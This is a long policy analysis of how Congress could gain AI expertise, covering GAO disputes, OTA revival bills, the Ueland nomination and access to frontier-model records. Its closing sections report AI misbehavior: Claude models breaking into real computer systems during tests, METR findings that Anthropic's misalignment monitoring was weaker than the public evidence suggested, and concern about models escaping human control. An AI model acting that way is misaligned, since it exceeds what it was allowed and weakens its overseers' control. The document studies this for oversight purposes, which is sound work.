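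### The lawsuit against Vice President Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to write a national energy policy. That April two senior House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked the GAO to find out whom the group had met. David Walker, then Comptroller General, sent a demand letter on July 18 and reported on August 17 that it had been refused. By then he had dropped his demand for minutes and notes, and was asking mainly for the names of the people at the meetings, the dates and subjects, how the group chose whom to meet, and what the work cost.

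The simplest way to stop a lawsuit was for Bush or the budget director to sign a certificate, but neither did. Cheney argued instead that the GAO had no right to the information. Walker sued on February 22, 2002, the first time a Comptroller General had gone to court for executive records under the 1980 law.

Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December without deciding who was right about the records. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy. Walker had suffered no personal harm, but he argued that he was acting as Congress's agent and that Congress needed the information to legislate and oversee the executive. Bates found that injury too vague. He also noted that Congress had done little to assert it, since neither chamber had authorized the suit and no committee had subpoenaed the records. Bates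 relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court had refused to let individual members of Congress sue over a loss of legislative power.

Walker announced in February 2003 that he would not appeal. He said he still thought the decision was wrong, but an appeal would take years and a lot of money. The Hill reported that month that Republicans had threatened the GAO's budget over the case. The GAO still published its study of the energy group in August, but it could not determine the group's full costs or how far outsiders had influenced the policy, which was most of what Waxman and Dingell had wanted to know.

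The decision came from one trial judge and did not bind other courts, but it gave agencies reason to think that a determined refusal might succeed. Congress responded with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which expressly authorizes the Comptroller General to sue for the records the office needs. The act answers Bates's point about authorization but perhaps not his point about injury, because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution and Congress cannot waive it. A committee that votes to issue a subpoena seems to have a stronger claim to standing. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the House Judiciary Committee had standing to enforce its subpoena to Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. An AI office that was refused records would therefore benefit from the support of a committee willing to subpoena them, but a committee led by the president's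 allies may be unwilling to do so.

### The cuts of the 1990s

The Congress that closed the OTA also cut the GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years, from roughly $449 million in fiscal 1995 to $333 million in fiscal 1997. The decline had started earlier, under a Democratic Congress. Walker later testified that between 1992 and 1997 the GAO lost 33% of its budget after inflation and 39% of its staff, which fell from about 5,300 people to a little over 3,200.

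The GAO closed field offices and largely stopped hiring for about five years. Walker complained that this left the agency short of younger staff to replace those about to retire. The GAO never regained its earlier size, although the government it audits has grown. A hiring freeze would do even more damage to an AI team, whose members' knowledge can go out of date in a year or two.

### Technology assessments and audits of AI

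The GAO's technology work began in this reduced agency with the biometrics pilot of 2002, and 15 more assessments followed by 2019. That year, at Congress's direction, the GAO set up a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). According to the Congressional Research Service, the GAO planned to increase the unit's analysts from 49 to 140. STAA has since at least doubled in size, to more than 100 people. Its size is not directly comparable to that of the OTA, which could employ 143, because STAA's staff also help the GAO's auditors with technical questions. Some in Congress would like to enlarge STAA further instead of reviving the OTA.

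STAA and its predecessor have published on AI since 2018, beginning with a general assessment of its opportunities and risks. Three later studies covered AI in drug development, patient care and medical diagnosis. In 2021 the GAO issued an accountability framework, which contains questions for auditors about how an agency governs an AI system, what data the system uses, how well it performs and who monitors it afterwards. Between June 2024 and April 2025 the unit published three assessments of generative AI, covering its commercial uses, training and effects on people and the environment.

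In the last of these, STAA found that generative AI uses a lot of energy and water but that companies generally do not report the details. STAA had no power to obtain the missing data, so it relied on outside estimates, most of which covered the energy used to train models.

Full assessments are also slow. The biometrics pilot took about a year, and they still take about that long or longer. The first one on generative AI came out 19 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. STAA also writes two-page briefings called Science & Tech Spotlights, which are much quicker to produce. One on generative AI appeared in June 2023, a year before the full assessment. Spotlights are useful introductions for members new to a subject, but they are too short to settle a dispute between an agency and its critics.

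Congress has learned things about government AI from the GAO's audits that it could not have learned from a general study. When the GAO asked federal agencies in 2021 about facial recognition in criminal investigations, 13 did not know which outside systems their employees were using. For a December 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, the GAO checked the lists of AI uses that agencies must keep. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but 15 of the 20 lists were incomplete or inaccurate. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. A separate audit of the Department of Homeland Security found that one of the two cybersecurity tools on the department's list was not AI.

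These errors are a reason to be cautious about the newer total of 3,611 uses across the executive branch, which is also self-reported by agencies. The same caution applies to the ninefold rise in generative AI uses that Rozenshtein describes. That rise matches a GAO count from July 2025, in which 11 agencies reported 32 uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

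In most of this work, the GAO checks whether an agency has an accurate list of its AI systems, a policy for them and someone in charge. Auditors are good at these checks, which matter because Congress cannot oversee a system that the agency itself has lost track of. But the checks reveal little about whether a model gives wrong answers or would behave badly in an unusual situation. To find that out, the GAO would have to run its own model evaluations.

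### Findings against the White House

The GAO's most serious conflict in decades has been over impoundment, in which a president holds back money that Congress has appropriated. The 1974 law that created the CBO restricts this practice. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not approve, the administration must release the money. The Comptroller General reports violations to Congress and can sue for the money's release after giving Congress 25 days' notice. Elmer Staats filed such a suit in 1975 over housing funds, and President Gerald Ford's administration released the money before the court ruled.

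In 2025 the GAO found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, libraries and the Head Start preschool program. The administration also used "pocket rescissions", which are requests to cancel funding made so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45-day review period ends. In September 2026 the GAO concluded that one of these requests, covering $810 million, was illegal, as Krawzak (2026) reports in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*.

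Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that the GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal conclusions depended on whether Democrats held the White House. But under President Barack Obama, a Democrat, the GAO found in 2014 that the Defense Department had broken the law by moving five prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay without notifying Congress in time, and in 2015 that the Environmental Protection Agency had used covert propaganda to promote a water rule. Republicans can cite a 2021 decision in which the GAO excused President Joe Biden's pause in border wall spending as a delay needed to carry out the program. The record does not support Vought's claim as he put it, but a few rulings cannot prove that the office is evenhanded.

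The administration also argues that the GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to the legislative branch. This is partly right, since after *Bowsher* the GAO cannot order an agency to spend money, and its legal opinions do not bind the president. But the 1980 law still requires agencies to provide records, and the Court in *Bowsher* did not question Congress's power to investigate. The GAO has also relied on its place in the legislative branch, turning away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency in May 2025 on the ground that presidential orders did not apply to it.

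A lawsuit to release withheld money would test the argument properly. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court treated suing to enforce the law as an executive function, and the administration could combine that with *Bowsher* to argue that an officer of Congress may not bring such a suit. The Comptroller General could reply that the suit protects Congress's own power over spending. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding foreign aid, partly because it found that the 1974 law probably prevented aid groups from suing under another statute. If that view holds, the Comptroller General may be one of the few people able to bring such a case.

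Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee have tried to cut the GAO's budget and limit its power to sue over impoundments. In 2025 they proposed cutting the budget roughly in half, but Congress left it almost unchanged. In May 2026 the committee approved a 25% cut. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that the House version would also have barred the Comptroller General from suing unless Congress specifically authorized it. Either chamber could withhold that permission, so a president would be safe from a suit if allies controlled just one chamber.

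The Senate Republicans' draft of November 12 would give the GAO $860 million, nearly 6% more than in fiscal 2026, while the House cut would leave it with about $610 million. The Senate draft does not mention lawsuits. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, complained that even this draft spent too little on overseeing the executive. As of early December, Congress had until December 11 to pass the bill or another temporary measure. In 1995 the negotiators from both chambers wanted to close the OTA, but the GAO in 2026 has at least had defenders in the Senate majority, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

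### The nomination of Eric Ueland

Gene Dodaro finished his term as Comptroller General at the end of 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been the GAO's acting head since then. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at the White House budget office. No president had previously nominated a senior official from that office to lead the agency that audits it.

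By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties and both chambers recommends at least three candidates to the president to head the GAO. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes past selections. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names, and President Ronald Reagan chose Bowsher. After Bowsher left in 1996, the parties could not agree and sent separate lists. President Bill Clinton had his own list and picked Walker, who was on all three. The parties also sent separate lists to Obama, who appointed Dodaro in 2010 after the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates.

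This time the commission did not meet. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until eight the next morning. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, said Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that each party had made its own list the last time. The parties had made separate lists, but in the earlier cases the commission had first taken applications and interviewed people.

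Ueland's critics say he would have to judge actions he helped carry out. Murray said he had organized the administration's mass firings, and called giving him the job "lunacy". His supporters could point to his long career in the Senate, where he was chief of staff to a majority leader and Republican staff director of the Budget Committee. At his hearing on November 19, he promised to oversee the administration he had served, according to Heckman and Newhouse's *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* (2026). The title is his reply to the charge of partiality. He also said he had hardly discussed his interest in the post with Vought.

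The promise persuaded John Curtis, a Utah Republican who had called Ueland a partisan choice. Talking Points Memo reports in *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) that Curtis said he had received clear commitments on the GAO's independence and would use any oversight powers necessary to make Ueland keep his word. Those powers are weak, because removing Ueland against the president's wishes would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers or a conviction by the Senate. If the Senate confirmed him in December, he could serve until 2041. The protections that let a Comptroller General defy a president would also make it hard to remove one who chose never to send a demand letter or file a suit.

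Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, has been harder to convince. He said in November that he could not imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from the people who had put him in the job. By December 2 he was insisting that he objected to the White House bypassing Congress, not to Ueland himself, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026).

The committee approved Ueland on December 1 by eight votes to seven, along party lines. Tillis then kept the nomination out of a group that the Senate planned to confirm in a single vote. On December 4 he also refused to let the Senate speed up the nomination, so Republican leaders had to decide whether to spend some of their last days in the majority on it (Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*, 2026). The Senate had not voted on Ueland by that date.

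If the nomination fails, Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who will take over the committee in January, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has committed a Democratic majority to a bipartisan process, according to Heckman's *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (2026). But only the president can nominate someone, so Democrats could reject Trump's choices but couldn't install their own. An acting head could then run the GAO for a long time, as Dodaro did for more than two years before Obama appointed him.

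## Choosing the form: a revived OTA, a larger GAO unit or another arrangement

The law that created the OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. It could also enlarge its existing staff at the GAO and the CRS, create a small advisory office, or pay for expertise outside its own agencies. Members have tried and failed to revive the OTA several times since 1995, and they are trying again in late 2026. The fight over who will lead the GAO makes it riskier to keep most of Congress's technical staff there.

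### Paying for the OTA as it was

The simplest option is to fund the OTA again under the 1972 act, which requires no new powers or structure. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, Takano (2024), a California Democrat who has led most of the recent attempts to revive it, asked House appropriators for $6 million to restore what he called the "already authorized" office. The office would again have a board split evenly between the parties, subpoena power and a right to information from executive agencies.

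A revived OTA would also inherit the old rule on requests, which left most members unable to order a study. The ban on operating laboratories or test facilities could be a worse problem for AI. Evaluating a model requires computers and access to the model, rather than a building full of equipment, so lawyers could argue either way about whether a team with rented computing power is a test facility. The office could pay contractors to run the tests, but it would then need staff who could judge whether the tests were done well.

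In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million for the OTA in the fiscal 2020 legislative branch bill. The proposal raised questions about how Congress gets independent scientific advice, according to *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019). The OTA stayed closed. When Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) requested the same amount for fiscal 2026, they recalled that a committee had once approved funding by voice vote, but the final spending law left it out. The House's support for the office disappeared at the same stage in 1995. The voice vote suggests that few members objected to funding the OTA, but its sponsors needed a negotiator on the final bill willing to give up something else for it.

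### Amending the 1972 act first

Takano and his allies have also tried to change the law, with a September 2019 bill that would have let every member of Congress request assessments (Martin 2019, *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*). It had sponsors from both parties, including Senator Thom Tillis, the Republican now holding up Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO. The bill would also have renamed the OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's backers wanted to "shed the baggage of the past", according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*.

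The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) and its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), are almost identical. Both would have made four main changes to the way the OTA worked:

- Any member or committee could ask for an assessment. The board would review the request, and the office would decide whether to take it on and explain its decision.
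- Staff could brief members, talk to them informally and help them draft bills without waiting for the board's review. They could also share preliminary findings.
- The office would have to publish the findings of every completed analysis. Under the 1972 act it may publish them but does not have to.
- The director could hire scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research institutions for limited terms.

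Letting OTA staff answer members' questions without board review would probably have mattered most, since full assessments were slow and most members could not order one. Letting every member order a full assessment could produce more requests than an office like the OTA could handle. It started about 20 projects a year, and Congress has 541 members, counting the delegates from Washington and the territories.

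The 2022 and 2023 bills would have required the office to do equal numbers of assessments for each party "to the greatest extent practicable", to ration the work fairly. Suppose Democrats submit 15 good requests and Republicans submit five. Read strictly, the rule would let the office take on only five from each party, for a total of ten, which is half its old workload. A party that disliked the office could slow it down by submitting few requests. The director and the board could still start studies of their own, and "practicable" leaves some room. Still, a sensible version would reserve a share of the work for each party and release whatever that party did not use.

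The two bills would also have had the leaders of both parties in each chamber jointly appoint the board's members, instead of the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore. Joint appointment gives the minority a say, but it could let one leader keep seats empty by refusing to agree. Every year the board would have had to tell the appropriations subcommittees how many requests the office received and what became of them, so those who set its budget would have seen how much members used it. Neither bill would have lifted the ban on test facilities or provided money.

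The 2023 bill attracted 11 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, and did not advance after its introduction, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. Some Republican support remained, as Tillis also sponsored a later Senate version, announced in Sen. Luján's *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*.

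### The bill of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act with three other Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. In Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Takano says that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" and promises members unbiased feedback on their bills. Obernolte, making a slightly different case, wants Congress to write laws that address complex problems without needlessly holding back innovation.

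*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. The 2022 and 2023 bills asked only that it work as quickly as possible. The new bill would also limit experts on leave from universities, industry or research groups to one year of service, whereas the earlier bills set no maximum. This limit would keep bringing in people with recent experience of AI, but most would leave before finishing a full assessment if the office worked at the OTA's pace. As in the earlier bills, the office would have to coordinate with the GAO and the CRS to avoid repeating their work. The new bill specifies no funding.

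A two-week deadline would address the complaint that the OTA's reports came too late, but it would also put more pressure on a small staff. The CBO's backlog has grown even though it has far more staff than $6 million would pay for. The office could also meet the deadline by counting short holding replies as answers, which wouldn't help the people who asked.

The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Four of the five will then belong to the majority party. Even if the new bill passes, they will still need an appropriation, and they could seek that first. The 1972 act lets the director start studies after consulting the board, so a director with funding and a willing board could take up ordinary members' questions before Congress amended the act.

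### Enlarging the units that already exist

The GAO's technology unit, STAA, already has more than 100 people, experience of assessing AI and the GAO's rights to agency records, which no new office could quickly match. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, published a draft bill on the unit. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make STAA permanent by writing it into law, and would let any member or committee send it requests. Its staff would help members evaluate technology assessments and recommendations that the president or an agency sends to Congress. They could also give classified briefings and would watch for important trends without waiting for a request.

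The commission's draft names AI among the fields in which the GAO could hire specialists outside the usual civil service rules, and it would allow fellowships of up to two years. It would authorize $13.4 million a year, which seems too little to cover even STAA's current staff. Congress would have to renew the unit after ten years, following separate reports on its value from its director and the Comptroller General.

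The main objection is that the Comptroller General would have too much influence over STAA. The draft requires the Comptroller General to give STAA's staff "complete research independence", but the Comptroller General would also appoint the unit's director after consulting the committees and could choose its other staff. A Comptroller General who wanted to avoid trouble with the White House could hire cautious people and give them uncontroversial work, without having to suppress a report. Making STAA permanent protects it from a reorganization of the GAO but does little to prevent this.

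One advantage of strengthening the CRS is that members already know how to use it. Any member can send it a question, and it can usually answer faster than an office that convenes expert panels. With more AI specialists, it could explain a model's test results to a new member who sits on no relevant committee. But the CRS has to cover every subject that comes before Congress, and a large new duty could overload it, as the Senate committee feared in 1995. Its analysts would also mostly interpret tests that others had run.

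### A science adviser for Congress

When Takano's 2019 bill came out, Congress was waiting for a study it had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how to run government. Schuman and Graves (2019) wanted new hearings once the study appeared, to see where it agreed with the legislators. The academy proposed a small science adviser's office. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has now drafted a bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), to create one called the Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) presents the office as a hub for the scientific resources Congress already has.

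The Speaker and the president pro tempore would appoint the adviser for a renewable five-year term from six candidates, three from the CRS and three from STAA. If the adviser came from the CRS, the deputy would come from STAA, and vice versa. On request, the office would explain or assess a scientific question for any member, lend its experts to committees and help committees hire their own. It would also keep a database of scientific fellowships in Congress.

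An adviser who knows both agencies could save a busy member days of calls to the wrong people, and the office would cost little and be hard to accuse of duplication. But its usefulness would depend on the experts it could refer members to. The draft would also rule out an adviser from a university or an AI laboratory, and either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution. Agencies would have to disclose the information the adviser asked for unless a law forbade it, but the draft provides for neither a subpoena nor a lawsuit if they refused. Because the office could borrow staff from executive agencies and its monthly briefings would include contributions from technology industry leaders, members would again be learning about AI partly from the people they are supposed to oversee.

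Some proposals would help Congress use AI but not evaluate other organizations' AI. In testimony to House appropriators in March 2026, Wilson (2026) asked for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office and described staff who felt behind and did not know what the House's rules allowed. The month before, the House had begun offering AI training delivered by Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant it was introducing. Congress needs this sort of training, preferably from a provider that isn't selling the product, but a committee skilled at using Copilot could still be unable to tell whether an agency had tested its own system properly.

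### Outside academies, committees and states

Congress could commission more studies from outside bodies such as the National Academies. These bodies can recruit leading scientists for a single question, so Congress doesn't have to keep them on salary afterward. Their panels' consensus recommendations are more useful to members who want a scientific verdict than to those who want to compare options. Furnas and colleagues found that Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to trust the Academies. A committee that commissions a study also needs someone on its own staff to frame the question and interpret the answer.

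A good reason to put AI experts on committee staff is that they would hear about a bill while its text was still changing and could suggest questions during a hearing. Fellowships such as TechCongress already place technologists in congressional offices. But committee staff work for the chair or the senior minority member, so each party might end up with its own expert and no common set of facts. Staff also tend to leave when their party loses its majority, and two or three people cannot test a frontier model.

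State attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under state law, which an adviser to Congress cannot do. A technical staff shared among several states could learn a lot about AI products and would not depend on Congress for its budget. But it would serve Congress poorly as a source, because attorneys general choose cases they think they can win, most of them are elected politicians, and they have little power to inspect federal agencies. Evidence from an investigation may also stay confidential until the case is over.

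### Whether a new office would repeat the GAO's work

The case against reviving the OTA is stronger now than in 1995 because the GAO has since set up a technology assessment unit. A new agency would need its own director, lawyers and computer systems, and would probably recruit some of its best people from the GAO and the CRS. The $6 million its supporters have asked for is less than a third of what the OTA received in fiscal 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. Critics can reasonably object that this would pay for an agency's overhead but not for enough experts to justify it.

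Supporters reply that the agencies do different jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes the GAO as mainly evaluating existing programs and the CRS as having to cover every legislative topic quickly. The new office would combine fast answers on technology with longer studies. That description fits most of the GAO but not STAA, which already produces both short briefings and long assessments. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group, argues that Congress cannot keep pace while it relies almost entirely on the GAO and the CRS. That may be true, but it supports enlarging those two agencies as much as adding a third.

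A better reason for a second office is that the two would be vulnerable to different people. The president nominates the head of the GAO but has no say over the OTA's board. Congressional leaders can defund an OTA, as they did in 1995, but would find it much harder to manage without the GAO's audits. Congress could therefore set up a small OTA alongside a larger STAA. The OTA could question the GAO's conclusions and take up subjects that a timid Comptroller General avoided. Their work would overlap, which Congress should want on the most disputed questions about AI.

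It is harder to know whether members would use a new office. The Federation of American Scientists, which blames the OTA's closure on a lack of demand, urges any successor to the office to build demand from the start. The two-week deadline and wider rights to ask questions should help, but not much if Republicans come to see the office as a Democratic project. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) lists bias, or the appearance of it, among the problems Congress must address in rebuilding a technology assessment office. Having one Republican sponsor helps, but several senior Republicans defended the OTA in 1995 and failed to save it.

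If Congress can afford only one step in 2027, enlarging STAA would probably give it the most usable expertise soonest, provided both parties trust the GAO's next head. If the Senate confirms Ueland, or the post stays empty for years, the case for a separate office becomes much stronger. Funding a revived OTA from the GAO's budget would defeat the purpose, because it would weaken an agency that already has working legal access in order to fund an office with no staff yet.

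### How each form would handle a bill on testing before release

Suppose a committee must decide whether to make AI companies test frontier models before releasing them, and when the government may block a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that AI companies' lobbyists are circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or badly injuring over 50 people.

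An adviser could point out the problem with that wording within two days. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, but a court might well decide that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk. Tests also measure what a model can do, such as break into a network, while the harm depends on who uses it and how well the victims defend themselves. So a company could truthfully report an alarming test result and still argue that the government had no power to act.

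In two months, the adviser could examine how well the tests work. If two of every 100 new models are dangerous enough to block, a test that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag about 11 models per 100, only one or two of them dangerous. Members might still want the test, perhaps as a trigger for closer review instead of an automatic ban. They would need realistic error rates to decide, and the companies and executive agencies that run the tests have most of the evidence. In a year, an office with access could run its own evaluations and compare several ways of writing the law, although companies would probably have replaced the models it started with.

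The table gives rough estimates based on how the existing bodies work. The estimates for any new office apply once it has hired its staff, which could take a year.

| Form | Two days | Two months | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA under the 1972 act | A briefing, if staff already know the subject | An interim paper for the committee | Most of a full assessment |
| OTA under an amended act | Informal advice to any member on the draft's wording | Written answers and preliminary findings | Most of a full assessment, with early results shared along the way |
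| Larger STAA | A briefing based on earlier work | A two-page explainer and first interviews with agencies | A full assessment, or an audit of the government's own testing |
| Stronger CRS | A memo on current law and the draft's terms | A report comparing the rival bills | Regular updates, but few or no tests of its own |
| Science adviser's office | The names of the right experts | An expert on loan to the committee | A committee with technical staff of its own |
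| Small OTA and larger STAA together | Advice on the wording from either | Answers from one, agency records from the other | Two assessments that members can compare |
| National Academies | Little beyond existing reports | An agreed question and perhaps a panel | A report with recommendations, if the panel works fast |
| Committee experts | Amendments and questions for witnesses | A hearing and a revised bill | Follow-up on how companies and agencies respond |
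| State attorneys general | Public complaints and court filings | Demands to companies for records | Some evidence from investigations, much of it still confidential |

Members of Congress who ask for help on the eve of a vote will get roughly the same help from the Congressional Research Service, a good committee expert or GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The choice of institution matters more when there is more time and the answer depends on agency records and new tests. If a committee voted on AI testing rules after two months, it could have them expire after two years unless Congress renewed them. A year-long assessment would then be ready before Congress decided on renewal.

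## Obtaining access to frontier models, company records and classified information

An expert who sees only published material can find a weak argument in a company's safety report but cannot tell what the company left out. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, in which it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but put the gain at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below double and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was true, but a committee deciding how soon to legislate might want to know that the estimate was so close to double.

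An office that advises Congress may need four kinds of access, and no single legal power would provide them all.

| What the office needs | What it could learn | Most practical route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of released models | How often a public product fails | Buying it, as any customer can | Safeguards hide some of what the model can do |
| Unreleased models, or deeper access to released ones | What a model can do without safeguards, and what is coming next | An agreement with the company, or a law that requires access | The company can end a voluntary agreement |
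| Company safety records | Incidents, test results and gaps in monitoring | A reporting law, with a committee subpoena in reserve | The company decides what to record and how to describe it |
| Executive records on government AI | How agencies' systems perform and what the government's tests found | A duty on agencies to supply information | Secrecy, and weak remedies if an agency refuses |

### Testing the models

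Any office can start by paying for AI products sold to the public. If an agency uses a commercial model to sort benefits claims, staff could give the same model a few thousand invented claims and count its errors. But the agency may have given the model special instructions or data, and staff would need those too to judge the system the agency actually uses. Public products also refuse many dangerous requests, so it is hard to find out what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the office could test those models without asking anyone for access.

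Companies keep some models internal. Anthropic's August report disclosed one such model, called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider can test such a model only if the company chooses to cooperate or a law compels it to.

Outside evaluators have mostly relied on companies' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The pilot examined how likely these agents were to act against their developers' intentions (misalignment). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the depth of access allowed the evaluators to set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats their earlier projects had needed.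 METR also found it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to assess one model on its release. Periodic assessments would also suit a congressional office, which could plan its reviews around hearings and budgets instead of launch dates.

Congress could require this cooperation by law. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, argues that the president has no legal basis for requiring companies to submit models for vetting before release, and that a mandatory process would require an act of Congress. Such a law could give Congress's office access to the models at the same time as the executive branch's testers. Under *Bowsher*, the office could report its findings but could not decide whether a company may release a model.

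### Reading a company's safety records

Tests of a model reveal little about how a company manages it. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its biological weapons filters to traffic on the platforms where paid contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Tests of the public product would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, so self-reporting sometimes works, but outsiders learned of it only after it had lasted eleven months.

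A review from October 2026 gives the clearest evidence of what unpublished records can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to safeguards or training. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

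Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict for a worse reason. The reason matters to a legislator because models keep improving. Good monitoring might also catch problems in next year's model, but the limits of this year's model will not make the next one safe.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and did neither. It has since offered outsiders more access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and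 internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Giving evaluators more access has not meant more public evidence. On November 5 METR published two documents based on extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it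 could help other AI developers move faster.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to this kind of private assurance. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An office inside Congress could not publish trade secrets either, but it could show them to members in private, and a skeptical member could then ask another expert to review them.

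A request for records can also prompt a company to examine its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the scan had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

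In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed such incidents to the configuration error and said they were not evidence that its models had misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. A committee with its own experts could have asked for the transcripts and tested the explanation before accepting it.

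Congress has two main ways to get such records without a company's consent. A committee can subpoena them, which works best when its staff already suspect something and know what to ask for. Congress can also pass a reporting law, which can bring in facts it didn't know to look for. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. A federal law could require similar reports and name a congressional office among the recipients. Its drafters would need to avoid cutting off the information states already receive. Mowshowitz notes that a bill Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

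Hiring an outside evaluator is quicker than passing a law, but the evaluator can show Congress only what its agreement with the company allows. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Relying on the company for access also creates conflicts of interest.

### What the OTA's statute would allow

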